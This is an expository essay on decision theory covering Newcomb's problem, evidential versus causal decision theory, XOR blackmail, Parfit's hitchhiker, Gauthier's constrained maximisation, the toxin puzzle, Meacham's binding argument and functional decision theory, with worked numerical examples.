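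Huttegger limits the result to agents who act with "integrity", meaning that only their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept determine their choices. An agent might instead believe that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by thinking. This belief need not be irrational, and it can preserve the correlation. The correlation can be weak, since a gap of 0.001 corresponds to the 50.05% accuracy above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. EDT therefore still favours one box if the predictor keeps even a slight advantage over her self-knowledge.

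Lewis accepted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but he wanted a theory that people could also use when they can't tell exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that theories should be compared at their best, and that causal decision theory also requires a lot of the people who follow it.

The theories also disagree on some other problems. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a case in which Death has predicted whether a woman will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city he predicted. Survival is worth 10 to her and fleeing costs 1. If she has a random device to decide for her, a leading causal treatment recommends fleeing with a probability of 0.474. In a version of the model that Khan considers plausible, an evidential deliberator usually ends up certain to stay or certain to flee, depending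 on her initial credences.

### Dummett's dilemma for causalists

Other evidentialists keep one-boxing and ask the causal theorist to justify the notion of cause that the argument for two-boxing relies on. *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) starts from a story that the philosopher Michael Dummett told in 1954. A man discovers that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it.

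Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which turns the story into a Newcomb-style case. Someone posted the envelope the day before, so the man saves twopence by keeping quiet, whatever is in it. Dummett at first called the connection "quasi-causation", but ten years later he was prepared to speak of causing something in the past. If "Click!" really causes the absence of a bill, then CDT itself recommends saying it. A one-boxer can likewise claim that taking one box causes the million to be there.

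To reject the claim, a causal theorist needs a test for what counts as a cause. She might use one that doesn't mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come later than their effects. Price and Liu then ask why an agent should let that test limit what she does when ignoring it reliably gets her what she wants. Alternatively, the theorist can say that one thing causes another when it would make sense for an agent to do the first in order to get the second. But then we have to know whether one-boxing makes sense before we can identify the causes in Newcomb's problem, so we can't use CDT to find out.

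Appealing to counterfactuals doesn't obviously help the causalist. In 1981 Terence Horgan, who defended one-boxing, pointed out that the causal argument is circular. Causalists say that the one-boxer would have done better to take both boxes, but that counterfactual holds the past fixed, and the dispute is about whether such counterfactuals should guide choice. Price and Liu go further and contest the counterfactual itself. Their one-boxer insists on the back-tracking version that Lewis ruled out, according to which taking both boxes would have left her poorer.

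Some defenders of evidential decision theory are willing to concede the smoking lesion case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. People in that case who stop smoking to improve their odds get cancer as often as smokers do, and a causal decision theorist can show this without relying on any disputed claim about causes. In Newcomb's problem, however, one-boxers do end up with more money than two-boxers.

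The comparison with "Click!" is weaker than it looks. Dummett stipulated that nothing else explained the regularity, but in Newcomb's problem something usually does. The agent's earlier state of mind leads to both the prediction and her choice, so backward causation is not needed to explain why they match. Price and Liu would answer that the causal facts remain open to dispute as long as both sides agree that one-boxers get rich. Their dilemma is therefore only as strong as the appeal to those riches, but it does show that causalists need to explain why causation, as they understand it, should govern choice.

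### Acts, policies and what the agent has already seen

Although one-boxing is also the best policy to choose in advance, EDT evaluates acts rather than policies, using whatever the agent knows when she acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that a follower of EDT takes both boxes if they are transparent, because her choice gives her no evidence about contents she can already see.

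This gives her a reason to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1, and the predictor has predicted both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. She knows that if she sees inside, she will take both boxes whatever she finds. With the 99% predictor, she should by her own formula pay up to $979,000 to avoid finding out, even though the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

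Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this case is decisive. The agent has a reason to avoid the bad news beyond its being unwelcome, since she wants to stop her later self from making what she now regards as a mistake. But the case shows a conflict within EDT between the act she will prefer later and the plan she prefers now.

Everitt and colleagues found that EDT extends naturally to a series of decisions in two ways, while CDT does so in only one. An agent using EDT can treat as evidence either her next act alone or the whole policy she will follow from now on. Even the policy version takes her past observations as given, so it doesn't return her to the standpoint she had before she made them.

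### The termite letter

A problem known as XOR blackmail shows how costly this can be. "XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, works out what she would do on receiving a certain letter, and sends it if and only if exactly one of these holds:

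- she has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- she has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter states this rule. (Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" in *termite dilemma*, a page on the forum LessWrong. The predictor had nothing to do with the termites and isn't threatening her.)

Suppose the letter arrives. The rule then implies that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. A follower of EDT pays, because paying is much better news. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so either way it leaves her $1,000 worse off.

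Now consider the same choice as a policy, before any letter has come.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Someone who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Suppose 1% of houses have termites. Before the letter comes, her policy is no evidence about her own house, so the chance of termites is 1% whichever policy she adopts. The expected cost is $10,990 if her policy is to pay and $10,000 if it is to refuse. By the evidential formula, she should prefer to be someone who refuses, and would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refusing, but without such a commitment she still pays when the letter comes.

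Her preference reverses because the predictor selects who gets a letter. Payers and refusers have termites equally often, but payers get a letter only when they don't have termites, and refusers only when they do. Among people who get a letter, paying is therefore perfectly correlated with not having termites, although neither affects the other.

Soares and Levinstein say that the tickle defence can't rescue EDT here. They are right if she is certain that the letter is true, because introspection then can't break the link between refusing to pay and having termites. But if the predictor is merely reliable, and works from beliefs and desires that she can inspect, the defence applies as well as it does to Newcomb's problem. She could recognise that she is a payer, infer that her house is probably sound, and keep her $1,000.

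Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case with no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a light that is either red or green. It is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory, and he knows that he makes the same choice every time.

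If John never pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he always pays, he has rigged some of the red lights, so red is slightly weaker evidence of torture. In a refined version, which avoids a dispute about how to reason without knowing which round it is, the chance falls to about 87%. A follower of EDT who cares enough about avoiding torture will therefore pay. But payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers, half the time, so an evidential agent can't defend paying by pointing to better results. Before the first light, John himself would rather keep his money.

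Ahmed acknowledges that EDT recommends acts that scramble their own signals of bad news, and considers this defensible. An evidentialist who disagrees could instead apply the formula to whole policies, evaluated before she sees the letter or the light, and would then refuse to pay in both cases. But she would have to abandon Ahmed's instruction, because once she is holding the letter, she would most like to learn that she is about to pay.

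## The view that a rational disposition makes its acts rational

CDT and EDT both judge an act by what the agent believes when she performs it, so both allow that a policy can be worth adopting but not worth following when the time comes. Several philosophers reject this, holding that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have or carries out a plan that was rational to make.

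### A ride out of the desert

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons*. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert. She stops the only other driver and promises him a large reward for taking her home, but she can't pay him until they get there. A blush or her tone of voice always gives her away when she lies. She cares only about getting home and keeping her money, and the driver will have no way of making her pay, so once home she would keep the money. The driver can tell that she wouldn't pay, so he leaves her in the desert.

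In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) arbitrarily values the rescue at $1,000,000 and sets the reward at $1,000. If the driver has a 90% chance of rescuing a traveller who would pay and a 10% chance of rescuing one who wouldn't, a traveller who would pay can expect 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and one who wouldn't can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

Parfit's traveller loses the ride because she can't hide what she believes, but Greene argues that her beliefs matter only as clues to what she will do. She might sincerely believe that she will pay while the driver foresees that she will change her mind. Because his decision depends on predicting hers, the case is a Newcomb problem with the box already open: by the time she decides whether to pay, she knows that he rescued her. Under CDT, she should keep the $1,000. She should also keep it under EDT, because her choice is no longer evidence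 about a rescue that she remembers.

### Constrained maximisation

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier thought that a theory with this result must be wrong about rationality. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves at the time, with constrained maximisers, who will pass up an advantage to keep a mutually beneficial arrangement, provided they expect the other party to keep it too.

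In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets 3. Straightforward maximisers never cooperate. Constrained maximisers cooperate when they recognise one another, but a straightforward maximiser sometimes fools them into cooperating.

Gauthier's argument doesn't need people to be perfectly transparent. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, that two of them recognise each other and cooperate in 80% of their meetings, and that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one in 20% of theirs. Constrained maximisers then average 1.3 points per meeting and straightforward maximisers 1.2. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the averages are reversed. With these payoffs, constrained maximisers do better only if people are more than 75% accurate at telling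 the two types apart.

Gauthier held that if being a constrained maximiser benefits the agent, it is rational to be one, and therefore rational to cooperate even when defecting would bring the agent more. *Preference's Progress* (1991) contrasts this with the standard theory, on which a choice is rational only if the choice itself maximises the agent's expected utility.

### Which commitments to keep

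In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) moved from general dispositions to particular commitments, using a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect and will gain nothing by helping him once he has helped her. Because he knows this, he doesn't help her, and they each harvest alone.

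She would get his help if she could sincerely assure him of hers. But she can't sincerely assure him that she will help if she believes that she won't have a good enough reason to. It would be even better for her to give a sincere assurance and then break it. Gauthier accepts that this can happen, since people change their minds, but denies that she can plan it, because an assurance she already means to break isn't sincere. The best course of action she can choose as a whole is to promise her help, receive his and then give hers.

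This leads to his later test. An agent should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it, even if breaking it would leave her better off still. The hitchhiker's commitment to pay passes this test because being at home without the $1,000 is much better than being in the desert with it.

Threats usually fail the test. Suppose the farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin unless her neighbour helps to maintain it, and he stops helping anyway. If she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made it, she would have kept maintaining the lane by herself, which she prefers to having no usable lane. So she has no reason to carry out the threat, and if she foresees this, she can't sincerely make it. Gauthier recognised that this undercut his earlier defence of deterrence.

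The test also has an awkward consequence for risky promises. In one of his examples, working alone is worth 5 to the farmer. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to her and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, for an average of 6.4. She learns which only after her neighbour has helped. If she is unlucky, returning the help would leave her with 0 instead of 5, so under the test she need not return it. But her neighbour can work this out. He gets 9 by working alone, 10 if they help each other, and nothing if he helps and she doesn't. A promise that holds only if she is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he turns it down. She then works alone and gets 5, whereas an unconditional promise would have been worth 6.4 to her on average.

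Gauthier deals with this by applying the test to policies. Over ten such harvests, a policy of always returning help brings her 64 on average, compared with 50 for working alone. One bad year need not leave her worse off than if she had never had the policy, so she can have reason to return the help even in that year. A policy of making and enforcing threats can pass the test in the same way. It cannot include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would lose her more if carried out than the whole policy could ever gain her, even if making the threat would give her the best prospects at the time.

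Under this test, an agent facing Newcomb's problem should keep a resolution to take one box if she made it early enough to influence the prediction, and drop it if she made it too late. Under CDT, too, committing to one box is rational only if the commitment can influence the prediction. But Gauthier holds that an early resolution also gives the agent a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

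Edward McClennen reached a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), a study of how to make a series of decisions. He opposed sophisticated choice, in which an agent treats her later selves rather like other people whose behaviour she has to predict. She starts with the last decision, works out what she will do then, and rules out any plan she won't carry through.

A sophisticated chooser in the desert foresees that she would keep her money once she got home, so she cannot adopt the plan "ride home and pay". She looks instead for a way to bind herself to paying. On Greene's figures, an enforceable contract would be worth up to $799,100 to her. If nobody can draw one up, she will probably stay in the desert.

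A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best overall, resolves to follow it, and later does what it requires because she resolved to. She gets the ride without needing a contract. McClennen described his theory as a defence of "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability", which Greene quotes with approval.

But resolute choice requires the agent to have made a resolution. Greene objects that in the classic Newcomb problem the agent first hears of the predictor when she already faces the boxes. She had no chance to make a resolution, so under McClennen's theory she should take both boxes, just as under CDT. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou calls cases of this kind, in which the agent already knows the prediction, "Newxin puzzles", combining "Newcomb" and "toxin".

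### The toxin puzzle

The toxin in that name comes from Gregory Kavka's puzzle, which Burgess compared with Newcomb's problem. A rich donor pays you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin that would make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you then drink it. In Gauthier's version, you are to drink the toxin at eight the next morning, and the donor is so good at reading intentions that you have little hope of fooling him.

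Suppose a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000. If you intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, you end up $990,000 ahead. Intending to drink it and then pouring it away would leave you $1,000,000 ahead, but you can't plan to do that, because if you plan to pour it away, you don't intend to drink it. At eight in the morning, whether you have the money is already settled, so drinking can only make you ill.

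| View | Intending tonight | Drinking tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Very profitable, but hard or impossible for someone who foresees that she will have no reason to drink | Irrational |
| Parfit's rational irrationality | Rational to bring about, even by making yourself irrational | Irrational |
| Sophisticated choice | Possible only if something will force you to drink or make it worth your while | Irrational without such an arrangement |
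| Gauthier's test | Rational, and you can do it simply by deciding | Rational |
| Resolute choice | Rational, and you can do it by resolving | Rational |

Gauthier defends drinking the toxin by imagining that, just before midnight, someone ties you to a couch and puts a tube in your mouth that will release the toxin at eight. If the donor would accept this as proof of your intention, and you had no better method, the million would be worth a miserable night. Deciding to drink would get you the same money without that night. Gauthier concludes that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

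The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that someone who binds herself in advance turns her future self into something like an automaton, which no longer makes a decision. So the person on the couch doesn't choose to drink at eight. Her case shows that being certain to drink is worth a lot at midnight, which Kavka never denied, but it doesn't show that someone who isn't bound would have a reason to drink.

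David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* describes a paradox without trying to resolve it. Forming an intention may serve someone's ends even though fulfilling it would not. Gauthier resolves the paradox by holding that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to act on it. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects two arguments for this claim. One treats the intention as a promise to oneself, which Levy denies it is. The other is Gauthier's appeal to self-interest.

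### Fisher's version

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* criticises Gauthier's 1980s formulation of the view and develops a version meant to be easier to defend. Such a theory needs care over timing, because being a one-boxer is valuable before the prediction but costly after it.

Fisher's theory uses what he calls a critical point, which in Newcomb's problem comes before the visit to the predictor. Unlike McClennen's theory, it can recommend one-boxing to someone who had never heard of the predictor, because a disposition needn't come from a resolution. It is less clear where the critical point should be if the predictor gathered its information before the agent was born, when she had no dispositions.

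Fisher thinks intuitions about examples give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* instead compares the theories by how well they serve the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality. Some of these uses suit his theory. People call choices sensible or foolish when they bring up children, give advice or decide whom to rely on, and in each case it matters how someone tends to act. But people also use the notion when they are standing in front of the boxes and want to know what to take. A causal theorist can say that a theory of choice has to serve this use, and evidence of how often people use the word in other ways won't refute her.

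### Meacham on binding

Defenders of the standard theories often say that agents in these cases suffer only because they can't bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this in 2004 with a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10.

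Whatever Eve does with the other pieces, taking this one makes her slightly better off, because no single piece can turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So she takes them all. The whole apple is worth 1, but she is expelled from Eden and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the general idea as the Binding Principle, which holds that a decision theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Even if Eve would be fine in that other problem, that doesn't excuse the advice she gets in this one.

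Greene makes the same point using the example of charm. A traveller charming enough to make any driver help her would also get out of the desert, but it would be odd to conclude that the theory is sound and that the stranded traveller's problem is her lack of charm.

Meacham concedes that a theory isn't at fault if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding. But some can. He describes one that tells an agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem she might face:

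Cohesive expected utility of a strategy = Σ P₀(world : strategy) × U₀(world)

P₀ and U₀ are her initial credences and utilities, and the sum runs over all the ways the world might be. The colon can stand for a causal or an evidential connection, so the theory has both a causal and an evidential version. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation, given what she has learned. She doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment. (The 2009 draft says "committal" where the published paper says "cohesive".)

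An evidential agent who reasons this way pays the driver who brought her home. She also refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives, because refusing is the cheaper policy from her initial standpoint. In both cases she does what an ordinary evidential agent would have committed to in advance.

Meacham acknowledges that the theory has some strange results. For example, an alcoholic might like the atmosphere of her local bar but believe that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she expects to drink. Under ordinary decision theory she should stay at home.

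Much also depends on her initial credences, which might be the ones she would have with no evidence at all. Greene objects that such an agent wouldn't know whether the prediction had already been made. If she thought it equally likely to be past or future, a policy of paying would have only a 50% chance of helping, and she would refuse to pay more than $500,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000. This is a serious problem for the causal version. The evidential version can avoid it, because her strategy is evidence about a prediction even if it has already been made. Greene's own proposal keeps causal expected utility but evaluates plans from the beginning of the agent's life, or even from the beginning of everything, so that every prediction about her is still to come.

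### Paying for a benefit already received

The central objection to all of these theories is that the traveller has no reason to pay once she is safely home with $1,000 in her hand. She was rescued because the driver expected her to pay, but nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. She wanted to be a payer because it would get her home, and that reason no longer applies.

Gauthier replies that the objector is applying the wrong standard. The agent cares about how her life goes, and that depends on her whole way of deliberating, which affects her life through the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. If paying belongs to the way of deliberating that serves her best, paying is rational. Gauthier sees no reason to accept the objector's parallel between acts and beliefs, on which each act has to be the most successful one available at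 the time, much as each belief has to be true.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) attacks the starting point of this argument. Gauthier began from the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent, and argued that this theory implies that people should believe his view instead. Shelly Kagan objected that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter. Gauthier later argued for his view directly, but Parfit thinks the revised argument still confuses the benefits of holding a belief, which are a reason to get oneself to hold it, with evidence that the belief is true.

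Parfit also shows how hard it is to say when a disposition has to be beneficial. At first Gauthier required only that the agent had good reason to expect a benefit when she acquired it. That would make it rational for Parfit's threat-ignorer to let a bomb kill him, a conclusion Gauthier once accepted. Gauthier then required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. But suppose that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that rescuers have just landed on his island. To survive until they reach him, he only has to give in to a threat and hand over a coconut. His disposition has done him more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse and die.

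The natural repair is to require that the disposition be good for the agent when he acts on it. This handles the case of the man on the island, but it no longer supports the case Gauthier most wanted to defend. Being trustworthy benefits people while they are making agreements. When they have to keep an agreement and no new one depends on their doing so, it only makes them worse off. The traveller's disposition to pay benefited her greatly in the desert, but once she is home its only effect is that she loses $1,000.

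This is a strong argument against judging acts by dispositions alone, but a weaker one against the idea that a plan can give reasons. The driver accepted the traveller's offer and everything turned out as the traveller intended, whereas the threat-ignorer's disposition is about to kill him in a situation he adopted it to avoid. A defender of plans could say that an agent should carry out a plan that is working and drop one that has gone wrong, but would still have to explain why a plan's success gives the traveller a reason to pay for the part of it that is already over.

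Andreou takes up that task in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. She defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even if it conflicts with the preferences that go with one's present perspective. One defence she examines is that it can be rational not to reopen a question one has already settled. A traveller who has decided to pay and doesn't reopen the question will pay. But this defence no longer applies if the traveller stops at the door and asks herself whether to pay, and she then needs some other reason to do so.

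Andreou's more distinctive suggestion is that good plans and bad acts conflict because we evaluate them in different ways. What someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. A person writing the first line of a letter is writing a letter, and the traveller taking out her wallet is completing an exchange that began in the desert. Andreou distinguishes evaluating something "on the whole" from evaluating it "through time", and argues that the verdicts on an act and on the way of deliberating won't conflict if both are evaluated in the same way. If the traveller looks at the exchange as a whole, including the payment, it was clearly worth making.

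The objector can accept all of this and still say that the traveller at the door can either finish the exchange or abandon it, and that abandoning it leaves her $1,000 richer. Andreou gives a reason to doubt that this comparison must always decide which choice is rational. If it did, agents who could rely on themselves would have to pay for contracts and penalties just to make themselves do what they had already planned, which Andreou suggests would be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of cooperation. Her suggestion helps most when there is a plan to complete. It helps less when someone walks into a room, finds two boxes and learns that a stranger predicted her choice last week, because she has not begun anything that taking one box would finish.

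## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a decision function

According to functional decision theory, a person has a reason to take one box even if she made no plan or vow before entering the room. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the idea that she has some method of getting from her beliefs and aims to an act, and that a good predictor must have worked out what this method would lead her to do. The output of her method therefore matters both in her own choice and in the predictor's earlier reasoning about her. She should ask which output would have the best results, taking both into account.

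Functional decision theory (FDT) developed from timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky presented in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) as an extension of the causal approach. His forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* reduces the earlier theory to one rule: an agent should choose as if she were settling what her computation outputs, both in her own head and wherever a copy or simulation of it runs. FDT also generalises updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

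### Two calculators

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind this match subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. The connection holds even if the calculators have quite different designs, and a fault in one would weaken it without removing it.

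Any two calculators on Earth have a shared history, but their agreement doesn't depend on it. If humans and some distant species had each discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* adds an argument about what an observer can know. Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both multiplying 123 by 456, and you know exactly how each is built but haven't worked out the answer. In an ordinary causal graph, once you know everything that leads up to each display, seeing one should not change what you expect the other to show. But when you learn that the display on Mars shows 56,088, you expect the same on Venus. You lacked a fact of arithmetic, so the graph needs an extra node for the answer to the multiplication.

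Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

### The formula

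A follower of FDT performs the act that this formula picks out:

argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

- The letter a stands for an act open to her, and "argmax over a" means the act for which the quantity that follows is largest.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E its expected value.
- P is her set of credences. It includes credences about mathematics, such as a high one that 6288 + 1048 is 7336.
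- G is a graph of what depends on what. It covers causal dependence and also dependence on the outputs of functions.
- x is what she has observed.
- FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her model of the world. It stands for the output of her decision function when its inputs are P, G and x.
- "do" means that she sets this output to a, works out everything that depends on it according to G, and leaves the rest alone.

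The formula contains a name for its own output, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent needs only a label for the output, and can use that label before knowing what the output is.

In the same notation, the causal formula is argmax over a of E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]. A causal reasoner intervenes on her physical act and treats x as evidence about the world. A functional reasoner intervenes on her function, and uses x only to identify which of its outputs she is choosing. (The second difference matters most when she can see into the boxes.)

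Applying the "do" to her function's output is difficult because, if the function outputs "one box" on certain inputs, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. To consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose something logically impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding this by having her ask what would happen if she used a different function, but she would then have to suppose that the predictor had modelled that different function, which raises the same problem. They accept that the lack of a theory of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They also observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible.

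In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that FDT's proponents give no method for calculating probabilities on the supposition that a decision function has a different output. MacDermott and colleagues, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this an epistemic problem. A researcher could in principle estimate the probabilities that CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to people facing the same decision and recording the outcomes, but no known experiment would show what would happen if a function had a different output.

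So somebody has to supply G before the formula can give exact answers. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more generally that decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as aids to intuition, without defining them well enough to derive formal results. This informality does little harm in simple cases, because the story makes it fairly clear who is modelling whom.

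### Cooperating with a twin

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason alike choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each cares only about her own winnings.

A causal reasoner defects, because that gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin defects for the same reason, so they get $1,000 each.

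A functional reasoner sets the output of the function that both of them are computing.

1. If the output is "cooperate", her twin cooperates too, and she gets $1,000,000.
2. If the output is "defect", her twin defects too, and she gets $1,000.
3. The first is better, so she cooperates.

A follower of FDT never considers the $1,001,000, because to win it the same function would have to give one answer in her room and another in her twin's. She doesn't need to care about her twin to cooperate. A follower of EDT also cooperates, but because cooperating would be evidence that the twin is cooperating too.

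Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a group of ten. Each member can pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If everyone knows that the whole group follows CDT, and nobody already expects the others to vote, nobody votes. Ten followers of FDT all vote, and each gains $999,000. The example depends heavily on the voters reasoning alike, which real voters seldom do. As MacDermott and colleagues note, people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but anyone with a program's source code can copy it.

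### Newcomb's problem worked through

On this view, the predictor's accurate model of the agent in Newcomb's problem serves as the agent's twin. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The agent supposes that her function outputs "one box". She then takes only the opaque box, and the chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it is 0.99. The expected value is $990,000.
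2. She supposes that her function outputs "both boxes". The chance of a full box is now 0.01, and the expected value is $11,000.
3. She takes one box.

Having reached this conclusion, she is almost certain that the million is there, but she still leaves the other box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that changing her mind would also be an output of her function. If she imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine the function giving a different answer, in which case the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty. She doesn't believe that anything travels back in time from her choice to the prediction.

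Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. A causal theorist compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum itself remains 7336. If the prediction instead varies with the decision function's output, taking both boxes no longer dominates, so an appeal to dominance only restates the causal way of comparing acts.

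They are right that the appeal isn't neutral. But calculators do break, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so a causal theorist who imagines an act that doesn't match the prediction is imagining something that occasionally happens. With such a predictor, the calculator comparison doesn't show that the causal comparison is incoherent. It only gives us reason to ask why the agent should give so much weight to the rare case.

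A follower of EDT arrives at the same two figures, but the two theories disagree in Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, where the agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she follows EDT, she treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has hit her, so she expects to lose $900 by taking it and takes the $1 instead. If she follows FDT, she supposes that her decision function outputs "take the $100". The chance of a ray hitting her doesn't depend on that output, so she takes the $100.

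She also refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives. Soares and Levinstein explain that if her function's output were "pay", the letter might come in different circumstances, but her house would be no less likely to have termites.

### Where each theorist intervenes

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories by means of mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism that governs each of these. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which determines what she does given what she observes. Leaving out the other mechanisms, two paths lead from her rule to her payoff:

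- decision rule → decision → payoff
- decision rule → prediction → payoff

| Theory | What the agent does with the graph | What changes in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Treats her decision as evidence | Her beliefs about her rule, the prediction and the payoff |
| CDT | Sets her decision, cutting the arrow into it | The payoff, by the first path only |
| FDT | Sets her decision rule | The decision, the prediction and the payoff |

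Soares and Levinstein condense their advice into a slogan: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." (They still want a recommendation about what to do. The agent isn't choosing which algorithm to have.)

The graphs show that FDT departs from CDT in more than one respect. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from rule to prediction is ordinary physical causation, because the predictor examined an agent who already had the rule. Someone who evaluated rules by their physical effects would therefore take one box. In the twin case, though, she would defect, because her rule physically leads only to her own decision. Her twin's rule matches hers because both come from the same source. To conclude that she should cooperate, a functional theorist must also treat the rule as abstract, so that supposing it different for one agent means supposing it different for every agent who has it. MacDermott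 and colleagues call this logical causation, as opposed to physical causation.

A causal theorist can object that even in Newcomb's problem, the agent can't now change the rule the predictor examined last week, any more than she can change the contents of the box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem. If the world is deterministic, a physical agent can really perform only one act, yet CDT has her choose by imagining herself performing others. In their view, any principled objection to her controlling her function is equally an objection to her controlling her act.

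The parallel is only partial, because a different output from the same function on the same inputs involves a contradiction, while a different act would require only a different past or a breach of the laws of nature. The reply therefore shows that causal theorists also choose by imagining things that can't happen, but it doesn't show that FDT's more drastic suppositions are equally safe.

### Why the same agent smokes

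In the smoking lesion case, a functional reasoner asks whether her getting cancer depends on the output of her decision function. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, and she would have had the lesion whatever the output was. She therefore assigns the same chance of cancer to smoking and not smoking, and smokes because she enjoys it.

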